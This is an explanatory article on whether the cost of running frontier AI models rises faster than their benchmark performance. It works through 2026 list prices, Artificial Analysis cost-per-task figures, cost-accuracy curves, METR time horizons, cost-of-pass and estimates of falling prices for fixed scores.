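# Is frontier AI progress getting more expensive faster than it improves? The evidence from cost and accuracy

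## What would it mean for AI progress to cost more than it gains?

The cost of frontier AI is the price of completing a task with the most capable models on sale. Buyers, developers and researchers compare it with performance to judge whether each generation of models gives more for the money than the one before. New models tend to score higher than those they replace, and running them on a hard problem often costs more, but the price of matching last year's best score keeps dropping. Two people who disagree about whether AI progress is expensive are often both right, because one is measuring the price of running the newest models and the other the price of matching an earlier score.

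A large language model is a program that a developer trains on a very large amount of text and then runs to produce more. Specialists call running the model "inference". The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and developers bill by the token. The list price is what a developer publicly charges per million tokens. It includes a profit margin, so it can change while the cost of the computation stays the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a list price for a top model of November 2026 of $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. Cache reads, which are input the company's servers have already processed and stored, cost $0.20 per million. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that the smallest models from Anthropic and OpenAI cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, one eightieth as much as the top model.

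Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. In many current benchmarks, the model works as an agent on a whole job, such as repairing a piece of software. It runs commands, reads the results and tries again, sometimes for hundreds of turns. The software that supplies the tools and manages the turns is called a scaffold. Most recent models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how many tokens the model generates before it answers, and the buyer pays for those tokens as well as the ones in the answer.

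METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures an AI agent's ability in human working time. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks, times them, runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which that curve reaches a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a horizon of four minutes for GPT-4. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

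### Why a cheaper token can go with a larger bill

An attempt at a task costs the number of tokens used times the price per token, added up over the kinds of token:

cost per task = (fresh input × input price) + (cached input × cache price) + (output × output price)

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks commercial models, calculates the average cost per task by dividing the total cost of running its Intelligence Index, a bundle of benchmarks, by the number of tasks in the bundle.

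A task can cost more after a price cut if the new model uses more tokens. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it cut the cache price from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens and left its other prices unchanged. Artificial Analysis (2026) still measured a cost of $3.76 per task at the highest effort setting, against $3.14 for Fable 5. The new model generated about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Without the price cut, each task would have cost about $5.16.

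Models with the same list price can also differ in cost per task. For short prompts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Meta's Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 all cost $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens. At the setting all three developers label "xhigh", they cost about $0.10, $0.12 and $0.25 per task, according to Artificial Analysis figures that Willison reproduced.

The effort setting can even determine whether a new model costs more or less to use than its predecessor. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and records the cost. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a list price 20% below that of GPT-6 Astra. Its drawing cost less than the older model's at high effort (11.55 cents versus 18.37) but more at maximum effort (88.71 cents versus 63.21). A single drawing per setting is thin evidence about either model in general, but it shows that a lower list price does not guarantee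 a lower bill.

A company's AI bill can rise even when each task gets cheaper, because the company may run more tasks. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a finding by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. At half the price and 5.5 times the tokens, the bill is 2.75 times as large. Bain's analysts gave several reasons: companies upgrade to newer models, each query uses more tokens, and teams hand over more work. Only the first two affect the cost per task.

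Average prices can mislead in the other direction. Part of the price decline that Fortune (2026) described in September came from customers switching to simpler models, which lowers the average price paid without making any model cheaper.

### Three questions about cost

"Is AI getting more expensive?" can mean at least three things.

- How does frontier cost change, meaning the cost per task of whichever model scores best at the time?
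- How does fixed-level cost change, meaning the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a given score?
- How does the cost ratio change, meaning the cost of a model's work divided by what a person would earn for the same task?

The three models below are invented. For simplicity, each model's cost per attempt doesn't vary by task, and a person earns $60 an hour.

| Invented model | Year | Score | Cost of one attempt | Longest task it usually manages | Human wage for that task |
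|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | $2.00 | 1 hour | $60 |
| B | 2 | 70% | $8.00 | 4 hours | $240 |
| C | 2 | 50% | $0.40 | 1 hour | $60 |

Frontier cost quadrupled, from $2 for A to $8 for B. The cost of a 50% score fell by four fifths, because C does for $0.40 what A did for $2. The best model's cost ratio on the longest tasks it can manage stayed at one thirtieth, but this result depends heavily on how long those tasks are for B. The ratio would have doubled to one fifteenth if B managed only two-hour tasks, and halved if it managed eight-hour tasks. On one-hour tasks, the ratio fell by four fifths whatever B can do, because a buyer would use C.

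The cost of reaching a given score can fall, and the cost of the top score can rise, within weeks of each other. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 matched Fable 5's score at 26% lower cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). Less than six weeks later, Fable 5.1 achieved the top score at a higher cost per task than either model.

One cannot answer any of the three questions directly from companies' spending figures. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, said that his team's computing cost far more than its employees, and Rogelberg quoted him as evidence that AI still costs more than human labour. The remark compares two budgets, but calculating a cost ratio would require knowing what people would have charged for the work that the computing did.

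### How to read a cost-accuracy curve

A benchmark score depends on how much computation the tester allows the model. An agent that runs out of tokens before finishing a task may succeed with ten times the budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore argue in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) that testers should report capability as a function of computation. AISI's *More compute, more capability* also criticizes single scores because they don't show when the tester chose to stop the agent.

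The function is the cost-accuracy curve, with money or tokens along the bottom and score up the side. Its horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic: each step to the right multiplies the cost, typically by ten. A straight line on such a chart has the equation

score = a + b × log₁₀(cost)

so that b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in spending. To gain d more points, the buyer must multiply the cost by 10^(d/b), wherever on the line they start. If b is 10 and a score of 50 costs $1, a score of 60 costs $10 and a score of 70 costs $100. The tenth point and the twentieth look equally far apart on the page, but the second ten points cost $90 and the first ten cost $9.

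Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that readers misread charts with a logarithmic cost axis because they are used to charts such as Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line means exponential progress. When the cost axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line means that steady progress requires exponentially rising costs. The line can't stay straight forever, because scores stop at 100%. Over the full range it is S-shaped, and roughly straight for scores between about 20% and 80%.

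In the September tests by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 at the lowest of its five effort settings, using 13.1 million output tokens, and 66 at the highest, using 143.7 million. It used eleven times the tokens to gain eight points, an average increase of about 35% per point, compounded. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76, or 38%.

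A new model can improve on an old one in three ways, each of which looks different on the chart. Its curve may sit further left, so that every score costs a constant fraction of what it did before. It may level off at a higher score. Or it may rise more steeply, so that each further gain requires a smaller multiple of cost. Forethought's essay counts the leftward shift as the least impressive, because dividing an exponentially growing cost by a constant only briefly offsets the growth. Telling the three apart requires results for both models at overlapping budgets, which developers do not always supply. When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, the low-budget version used more than 10 times the computation of the low-budget o1, and the high-budget version more than 1,000 times, so o3's higher score showed little about how it would have done on o1's budget.

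On a chart of models' costs and scores, the efficient frontier (or Pareto frontier) is the line through the models that no other model beats on both. In the chart that Willison reproduced in November 2026, Muse Ember at maximum effort was on the frontier, with a score of about 36 at $0.14 per task. Claude Haiku 5.5 at its "xhigh" setting scored about 34.5 at $0.25 per task and was not on the frontier, so a buyer who cared only about cost and score had no reason to choose it. A model on the frontier is not necessarily good value for everyone, because the model with the top score is on it even if it is also the most expensive.

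### METR's taxonomy of metrics

In July 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR set out the available measures in *Metrics of Agent Ability*. All derive from two curves: the agent's score as a function of spending, s_A(x), and a person's score as a function of spending, s_H(x). The main ones follow.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Score at fixed expenditure | s_A(x) at one chosen budget x |
| Expenditure at fixed score | The smallest x at which the agent reaches a chosen score |
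| Returns to expenditure | The slope of s_A, often on logarithmic axes |
| Time horizon | The human working time of tasks on which the agent matches a person half the time |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget x at which s_A(x) is still at least s_H(x) |
| Human-relative cost | What a person costs at a chosen score, divided by what the agent costs at the same score |

Expenditure at fixed score is the same measure as the fixed-level cost, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* charts a version of it for several score thresholds. Human-relative cost is the reciprocal of the cost ratio. The expenditure horizon, proposed by METR (2026), is the budget above which a person is better value than AI.

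Every cost measure in the table holds the budget, the score or the human comparison fixed. Frontier cost, which has no row in the table, holds nothing fixed, because the best score and the price of getting it both change when a new model arrives. Frontier cost can therefore rise even if every buyer is better off.

The taxonomy also bears on how much of AI progress the falling cost of a fixed score can measure. If each new generation of models only shifted the curve to the left, that falling cost would capture all of the progress. Cunningham sees some reason to think that new models instead reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price, which makes the earlier cost of those scores effectively infinite. Anyone who says that the cost of frontier AI "rose" to $3.76 per task is comparing the price of a new product with the price of an older, less capable one.

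### The cost of a correct answer

Cost per task counts failed attempts and successful ones alike. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed a measure that charges the failures to the successes. If C is the expected cost of one attempt by a model at a problem, and R is its probability of getting that problem right, then

cost-of-pass = C / R

If a model succeeds with probability R on each try, it takes 1/R tries on average to get the first success, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Each try costs C, so the cost-of-pass is C/R, which is infinite if R is zero.

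The invented models A and B, which cost $2 and $8 per attempt, might solve a hard problem 10% and 80% of the time. A would then cost $2 / 0.1 = $20 per correct answer and B would cost $8 / 0.8 = $10, so B would be half as expensive per correct answer despite costing four times as much per attempt. On an easy problem that both always solve, A is cheaper, at $2 against $8. Erol and colleagues also include a human expert as an option, assuming that a qualified one is nearly always right, and define the frontier cost-of-pass for each problem as the cost per correct answer of the cheapest option.

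The formula assumes that retries are independent, which is often false when success rates are averaged over many problems. METR reports that on tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeded half the time on the mixed third. Its overall success rate is then 50%, and applying the formula to that average gives two attempts per success. But after a first failure, the task is probably one that GPT-5 always fails, and a second attempt has only a one-in-six chance of success. Erol and colleagues avoid this error by computing the ratio separately for each problem, but the ratio is then infinite for any problem the model never solves.

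Retrying also requires someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Erol and colleagues left the cost of checking out of their main results, though their framework can include it. If a person must spend $5 checking each attempt at the hard problem, A's cost per correct answer rises from $20 to $70 and B's from $10 to $16.25, so checking costs favour the more reliable model. If the measure leaves out this cost, random guessing can score better than a capable model. Erol and colleagues showed this by having a small model guess at random on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It cost about $0.0002 per correct answer, compared with $8.07 for the best genuine model with an expert as fallback.

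### Faster than what? The unit of improvement

The claim that AI is getting more expensive faster than it improves is undefined until someone chooses a unit of improvement. Cost has a natural unit and a true zero, so "the cost doubled" has one meaning, but improvement has no natural unit or true zero.

The same gain in index points can be expressed as different percentages. The Decoder, a news site, compared the doubled cost of Claude Fable 5 with a performance gain of 5.7%. A full index run cost $9,940, against $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8. The score rose by about three and a half points, to 64.9, which closed 9% of the remaining gap to a perfect 100.

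Neither percentage means much, because the index is a weighted mixture whose scale its makers choose. Version 5.0.1 combines nine benchmarks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One is an Elo rating, the scale used to rank chess players by who beats whom, and the firm converts it by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Revisions also change the scale. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 in September 2026, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* lists it at 53 on version 4.3, with a different set of tests.

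Measuring accuracy on a single fixed benchmark avoids the shifting scale, but there is still more than one way to calculate the gain. In the two hypothetical upgrades below, the new model costs twice as much per task as the old one.

| Measure | Upgrade from 5% to 12% correct | Upgrade from 90% to 96% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.4 times higher | 1.07 times higher |
| Error rate | 1.08 times lower | 2.5 times lower |
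| Odds of success | 2.6 times higher | 2.7 times higher |
| Time horizon | 3.7 times longer | 3.9 times longer |

Measured by accuracy, the upgrade from 5% gained more than it cost, and the upgrade from 90% gained far less than it cost. Measured by error rate, the results are reversed. Cost-of-pass agrees with the accuracy measure because it is cost divided by accuracy. A correct answer becomes about a sixth cheaper after the upgrade from 5% (left-hand column) and nearly twice as expensive after the upgrade from 90% (right-hand column).

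The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Their logarithm, the log-odds, rises by almost the same amount in both columns (0.95 and 0.98). Log-odds can be negative and have no meaningful zero, so their growth can't be expressed as a percentage. How large a rise in log-odds would justify a doubled bill depends on the buyer.

The time-horizon row comes from the curve that links success to task length. In the version that Nguyen and Fithian use as their baseline, with p the chance of success and t the human time for the task,

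log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where α stands for the model's ability and β for how much harder tasks become each time their length doubles. The 50% horizon is the t at which the right-hand side is zero, which is 2^(α/β). A fixed rise in log-odds therefore multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. The table assumes tasks of equal length and a β of 0.5; a larger β would shrink both entries in the last row.

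Horizons are not an even scale either. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve, 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the models than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The ratio of cost growth to horizon growth would therefore have changed as models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range, even if the underlying pace of improvement had stayed the same.

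*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains why accuracy and horizon diverge. If a task consists of n independent steps and the model errs on each with a small probability ε, its horizon, the longest task it completes at a given success rate, is roughly proportional to 1/ε. Halving the error per step therefore doubles the horizon, even when accuracy on short tasks is already so high that it hardly changes. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but horizons have no upper limit. Neither do the "nines of reliability" that the paper also uses, which count factors of ten in the error rate, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three.

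Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice with two software engineers. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants all the work between checks to be right. Once the code is nearly always right, a better model gives her almost no benefit. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks at a tolerable error rate, and keeps benefiting as models improve. They then extended METR's trend in a stylised projection for frontier models and for a slower follower on a fixed budget. In the projection, the frontier models' lead in time horizon keeps growing, while their lead in success on four-minute tasks grows for a while and then disappears.

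## How fast is the cost of running the best model rising?

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the cost of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over those 19 months, the total increase would be between roughly sixfold and almost a hundredfold.

They collected token prices from old copies of Artificial Analysis' website in the Internet Archive, using each model's cheapest provider. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes benchmark results, supplied scores and token counts. They multiplied tokens by prices to get the cost of running each of three benchmarks once: GPQA-Diamond, the science test; a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software. For the frontier trend, they tracked the cost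 of the best-scoring model at each point in time.

Few models ever hold a record. The GPQA-Diamond data cover 93 models, but the frontier sample has seven entries, and those for the other two benchmarks have five each. Approximate growth rates for two of the benchmarks follow from the paper's regressions on these samples. One regression estimates the record holders' yearly gain in log-odds while ignoring cost (b), and another estimates the yearly gain at a fixed cost (b′) and the gain associated with a tenfold rise in cost (c). The record holders' cost then grows each year by a factor of

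10^((b − b′) / c)

For the mock AIME this is 10^((2.5 − 3.3) / −1.5), or about 3.4. For SWE-bench Verified it is 10^((1.00 − 0.77) / 0.30), or about 5.8. The published coefficients are rounded, so the true values could be from about 3 to 4 for the mock AIME and from about 4 to 9 for SWE-bench Verified. On GPQA-Diamond, c is so close to zero that the formula gives no usable answer, but 18 is presumably the figure for that benchmark, since neither of the other two values is close to it.

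For AIME, c is negative, which taken literally means that costlier record holders scored worse than their release dates would predict. Fitting three coefficients to five points can produce results like this. With so few points, one expensive release near the end of the period can also change the estimated growth rate a lot.

The benchmarks also differ in how much their record scores depended on expensive models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rising frontier cost to larger models and longer reasoning, but they suggest that record scores on the AIME and SWE-bench Verified depended more on reinforcement learning, a training method that doesn't directly make a model costlier to run. They left out the cost of cached input for GPQA-Diamond, where it hardly matters. For SWE-bench Verified, where it is a large part of the total, they had to apply current cache prices to past models.

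The period includes the switch from models that answer immediately to models that reason at length first. That switch may have raised costs only once, so extrapolating the trend is risky. The cost of running GPQA-Diamond rose across all the models in the data, not only those at the frontier. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant, although some models cost thousands of dollars to run on it.

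### How Artificial Analysis prices a task

The Intelligence Index covers the year since those data end. When Artificial Analysis introduced its cost per task in June 2026, it used a simple average over all tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* instead describes a weighted average, in which the firm averages the cost of tasks within each benchmark, then weights the benchmarks as it does for the score.

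The weighting matters because a few tasks are very long. Only 91 of the 5,156 tasks in version 5.0.1, under 2%, belong to AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated business projects with thousands of source files, but they make up 15% of the weighted average. Claude Opus 5 cost $17.79 per AA-Briefcase task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). At a 15% weight, that benchmark alone would add about $2.67 to the model's cost per task, which is more than the model's entire cost per task of $2.03 on version 4.1, which did not include AA-Briefcase.

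Cached input matters even more. An agent's software resends the whole history of the job to the model at every turn, and the developer charges the lower cache price for most of it. Running the index on Claude Fable 5.2 took 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens, a ratio of about 100 to 1. The output cost about $11,000. The input would have cost about $226,000 if none of it had come from the cache, and less than $6,000 if all of it had.

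Artificial Analysis calculates costs from the token counts that each provider reports and live measurements of how often the model's input typically comes from the cache. It doesn't use the cache rate during the test, which could be unusually high or low. A published cost can change without a new test, which may be why the firm gave $3.25 per task for Claude Fable 5 in June and $2.75 in July, both on version 4.1.

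Changes of version have a much larger effect. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost $1.67 per task on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, then $3.26 on version 4.3 and $6.24 on version 5.0. Its list price didn't change, but the tasks got harder and longer. In early September, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase and removed GPQA-Diamond, which the best models had nearly solved. Joining these figures into one series would show costs almost quadrupling for an unchanged model.

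### The record holders of 2026

Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of the index in January 2026 and dropped three well-known benchmarks, VentureBeat reported. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 led with a score of 53, according to a forum post, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and cost benchmarks are useful decision/guidance determinants* (2026). By early June, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached about 61. The table continues from there with costs, and each row compares a new leader with an earlier one. In every row but the last, Artificial Analysis published the figures being compared together.

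| Date (2026) | Index version | New leader | Score | Cost per task | Compared with | Cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3.25 | Claude Opus 4.8 (56, $1.78) | 1.83 |
| July | 4.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | $2.03 | Claude Fable 5 (60, $2.75) | 0.74 |
| 1 September | 4.1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | $3.76 | Claude Opus 5 (63, $2.34) | 1.61 |
| September | 4.3 | GPT-6 Astra (tied) | 53 | $3.26 | Claude Fable 5.1 (53, $7.63) | 0.43 |
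| By 27 October | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 | GPT-6 Astra (57, $6.24) | 1.61 |
| 9 November | 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58, $10.04 on version 5.0) | 2.64 |

The last row is the least certain because it spans a minor revision that may have changed costs slightly, and because Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60, came out at around the same time and may have led briefly. The first row also needs a qualification, because Fable 5 was off sale in mid-June and the best model customers could buy was again Opus 4.8, at $1.78.

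The cost of the leading model rose at four of the six changes and fell at two. Multiplying the six ratios gives the overall change without comparing dollar amounts from different versions. Statisticians link price indices the same way when the basket of goods changes. By this measure, the cost rose about 3.9-fold between early June and 9 November, an annual rate of about 26-fold. If the series stops on 27 October, the cost rose only 1.5-fold, an annual rate of about 3-fold.

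These two rates are close to the ends of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, and a single release separates them. The trend over these five months is upward, but it does not establish an annual rate.

### Higher prices or more tokens?

The change in a task's cost has two parts:

cost ratio = price ratio × usage ratio

The usage ratio compares the cost of the new model's tokens at the old model's prices with the actual cost of the old model's tokens. It therefore gives more weight to the more expensive kinds of token.

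The launch of Fable 5 in June is the simplest case. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* contrasted the doubled cost of a full index run with the 5.7% rise in score. Every list price had also doubled: input from $5 to $10 per million tokens, output from $25 to $50, and cache reads from $0.50 to $1. Dividing the cost ratio of 2 by the price ratio of 2 leaves a usage ratio of 1. The whole increase came from the price per token. (The split is slightly blurred because Opus 4.8, at half the price, handled some requests that Fable 5's safety filters had flagged.)

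On version 4.1, Fable 5's usage was lower than Opus 4.8's. Its cost per task was 1.83 times as high in the June figures, which implies a usage ratio of 0.91, and the ratio was 0.76 in the July figures. Part of Fable 5's higher price may reflect a bigger model, which needs more computation per token. Artificial Analysis (2026) saw a hint of this in Fable 5's factual knowledge, because larger open-weight models tend to have more of it.

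Fable 5.1 was the reverse: usage rose and the price of cache reads fell. It cost $3.76 per task, against $3.14 for Fable 5, and would have cost $5.16 without the cheaper cache reads. The usage ratio is therefore 5.16 / 3.14 = 1.64 and the price ratio is 3.76 / 5.16 = 0.73, which multiply to an overall cost ratio of 1.20.

Artificial Analysis put the saving from cheaper cache reads at about $1.40 per task. At $0.75 saved per million tokens, that means the model was rereading nearly 1.9 million cached tokens in an average task. Those tokens would have made up 36% of the bill at the old price but made up 12% at the new one, so another cut of the same kind would save much less.

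The same calculation works for other releases. All the models in the table below ran at maximum effort.

| Old and new model | Index version | Cost ratio | Price ratio | Usage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5 | 4.1 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 1.48 |
| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.1.1 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 1.64 |
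| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 4.3 | 1.64 | 2.50 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0 and 5.0.1 | 2.04 | 0.80 | 2.54 |

OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra used about a third fewer tokens. It cost about 60% more to run and scored six points higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On the firm's separate index of coding agents, Astra used only a third as many tokens as Sol, cost 15% more to run and scored seven points higher.

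Anthropic cut its prices by a fifth for Fable 5.2, but the cost per task still doubled because the model used about two and a half times as many tokens. It took an average of 44 minutes per task, compared with a median of 13 minutes for similarly priced models. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) described the model as strong but very expensive at full effort, and less efficient at medium and low effort.

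The two causes that Gundlach and colleagues named don't always occur together. At Anthropic, the price per token caused the increase in June, and heavier use caused the increases in September and November.

A cheaper product line can also become more expensive to run if its newer models use more tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6 and scored six points higher. Artificial Analysis calculated in *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) that once Sonnet 5's promotional price ended, the model would cost more per task than Opus 4.8, which scored higher.

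### List prices in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both raised the price of their top model during 2026 to $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, then cut it to $8 and $40 in November.

| Developer | Model | Date (2026) | Input | Cache reads | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Before June | $5 | $0.50 | $25 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June | $10 | $1.00 | $50 |
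| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | July | $5 | $0.50 | $25 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | September | $10 | $0.25 | $50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Before September | $4 | $0.40 | $20 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September | $10 | $1.00 | $50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | September | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |

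Both companies raised their top price by adding a new product line above the old one. Anthropic kept its Opus line at $5 and $25 when it released Opus 5, and OpenAI halved the per-token price of its Sol line. But a customer who always bought the best model paid 60% more at Anthropic in November than before June, and twice as much at OpenAI as before September.

The increase looks smaller over a longer period. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Anthropic cut the prices of its Opus line by two-thirds in late 2025. The earlier prices must therefore have been about $15 and $75, well above Fable 5's launch prices.

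Cache reads became cheaper even on the top models, falling from a tenth of the price of fresh input on Fable 5 to a fortieth on Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Agents' input consists mostly of cache reads, so the price of their typical mix of tokens fell further between June and November than the headline prices show. Anthropic's fast mode for the new models generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026).

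### Releases that scored higher and cost less

Opus 5 took the record in July at a lower cost than the previous leader, Fable 5. Its one-point lead on the main index is close to a tie. It used about one and a half times as many tokens as Fable 5 on that index, but cost less because its price per token was half as high. Its lead was wider on AA-Briefcase, where Artificial Analysis measured an Elo rating of 1,720 for Opus 5 and 1,574 for Fable 5, with Opus 5 costing 20% less per task. Opus 5 also beat Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase at the two effort settings below the maximum, at an even lower cost. Compared with Opus 4.8, the previous model in its line, Opus 5 cost 13% more at maximum effort and scored five points higher. At the next two settings down, it could beat Opus 4.8 for less.

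OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored four points higher and cost 31% less per task ($0.72 against $1.05), according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). The new model generated somewhat more output at the same output price, so the saving must have come from input, where OpenAI had halved the price of cache reads. GPT-6.1 Sol also scored five points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at 64% lower cost. It never led the index, but it came within a point of the top score on version 4.3.

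In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra at list prices 20% lower, with cache reads 60% cheaper. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that OpenAI's models now made up most of the efficient frontier. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on the coding-agent index. A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task, by Artificial Analysis' measurements.

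Even Fable 5.1, the model with the 20% cost increase, scored higher and cost less than Fable 5 at its second-highest effort setting. It scored 65 for $2.72 per task, compared with 62 for $3.14 for Fable 5. Frontier cost doesn't show this because it always uses the setting with the top score, however small the lead. The most expensive setting doesn't always score best, either. On version 5.0 of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the model at 50 for $10.85 per task on its second-highest setting and 49 for $13.04 on its highest.

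## How fast does the cost of a given score fall?

Since 2023, the cost of matching a benchmark score that some model has already reached has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year. Roodman (2026) estimated this rate for Epoch AI in *The plunging price of thought*, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Other estimates range from factors of less than 2 to 900 a year. They measure the price of different things (a token, a benchmark run or a correct answer) and cover different models, periods and scores.

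They also used different units. To compare them, we can convert each to an annual factor, which is last year's cost divided by this year's. If the cost halves every h months, the annual factor is 2^(12/h). If the cost falls by 47% a quarter, 53% remains after each quarter, so the annual factor is (1/0.53)⁴, or about 13. If the natural logarithm of the cost falls by r a year, the annual factor is e^r.

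### Price per token

In March 2025, Epoch AI took leading models' scores on six benchmarks and tracked the lowest token price of any model that could match each score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the rate of decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

Both ends of that range rest on few prices. The 900-fold figure appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA-Diamond. The lowest price for that score fell from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 in December, in a series of four prices. The fitted line falls 53-fold over those seven months, from $11.09 to $0.21, which would be roughly 900-fold if it continued for a full year. At the slow end, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell about ninefold a year, based on six prices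 over 18 months.

The measured rate of decline depends as much on the start date as on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to $0.13 in May 2024, and then only to $0.12 by December. A study with data starting in May 2024 would have found almost no decline.

Token prices also leave out how many tokens a model uses, so they can fall faster than the cost of a task.

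### Price per benchmark run

Gundlach and colleagues avoided that problem by pricing whole benchmark runs, using the data from which they also estimated the rise in frontier cost. For each benchmark, they fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log(p / (1 − p)) + β₂ × t + ε

The price is the cost of running the benchmark once on a given model at a given date, and p is the share of questions the model gets right. The terms on the right have the following roles.

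- β₀ is a constant that sets the general price level for that benchmark.
- β₁ is the premium for quality: how much the log of the price rises with the log-odds of a correct answer, among models on sale at the same date.
- β₂ is the change in the log of the price per year at an unchanged score. This is the number they were after, and e^(−β₂) is the annual factor.
- ε is the error, the part of a model's price that neither its score nor its date explains.

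They used log-odds to turn the S-shaped curve of scores against the logarithm of cost into a straight line. On GPQA-Diamond, the annual factor of 5.3 corresponds to a β₂ of about −1.67. A score that cost $10 to reach would cost $1.88 a year later and 35 cents the year after that.

The main results cover only models that were on the efficient frontier when they came out. If a model's price changed, Gundlach and colleagues entered each price as a separate observation. They left out price rises, which mostly occurred when cheap hosts stopped offering old models. That choice is defensible, but it can only make the measured decline faster.

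| Benchmark | Annual factor, efficient frontier | 90% interval | Annual factor, all models | Annual factor, open-weight frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 | Too few models |

A factor below 1 means the price rose. The interval for SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the three benchmarks in which models work as agents, extends below 1, so the price there may not have fallen at all.

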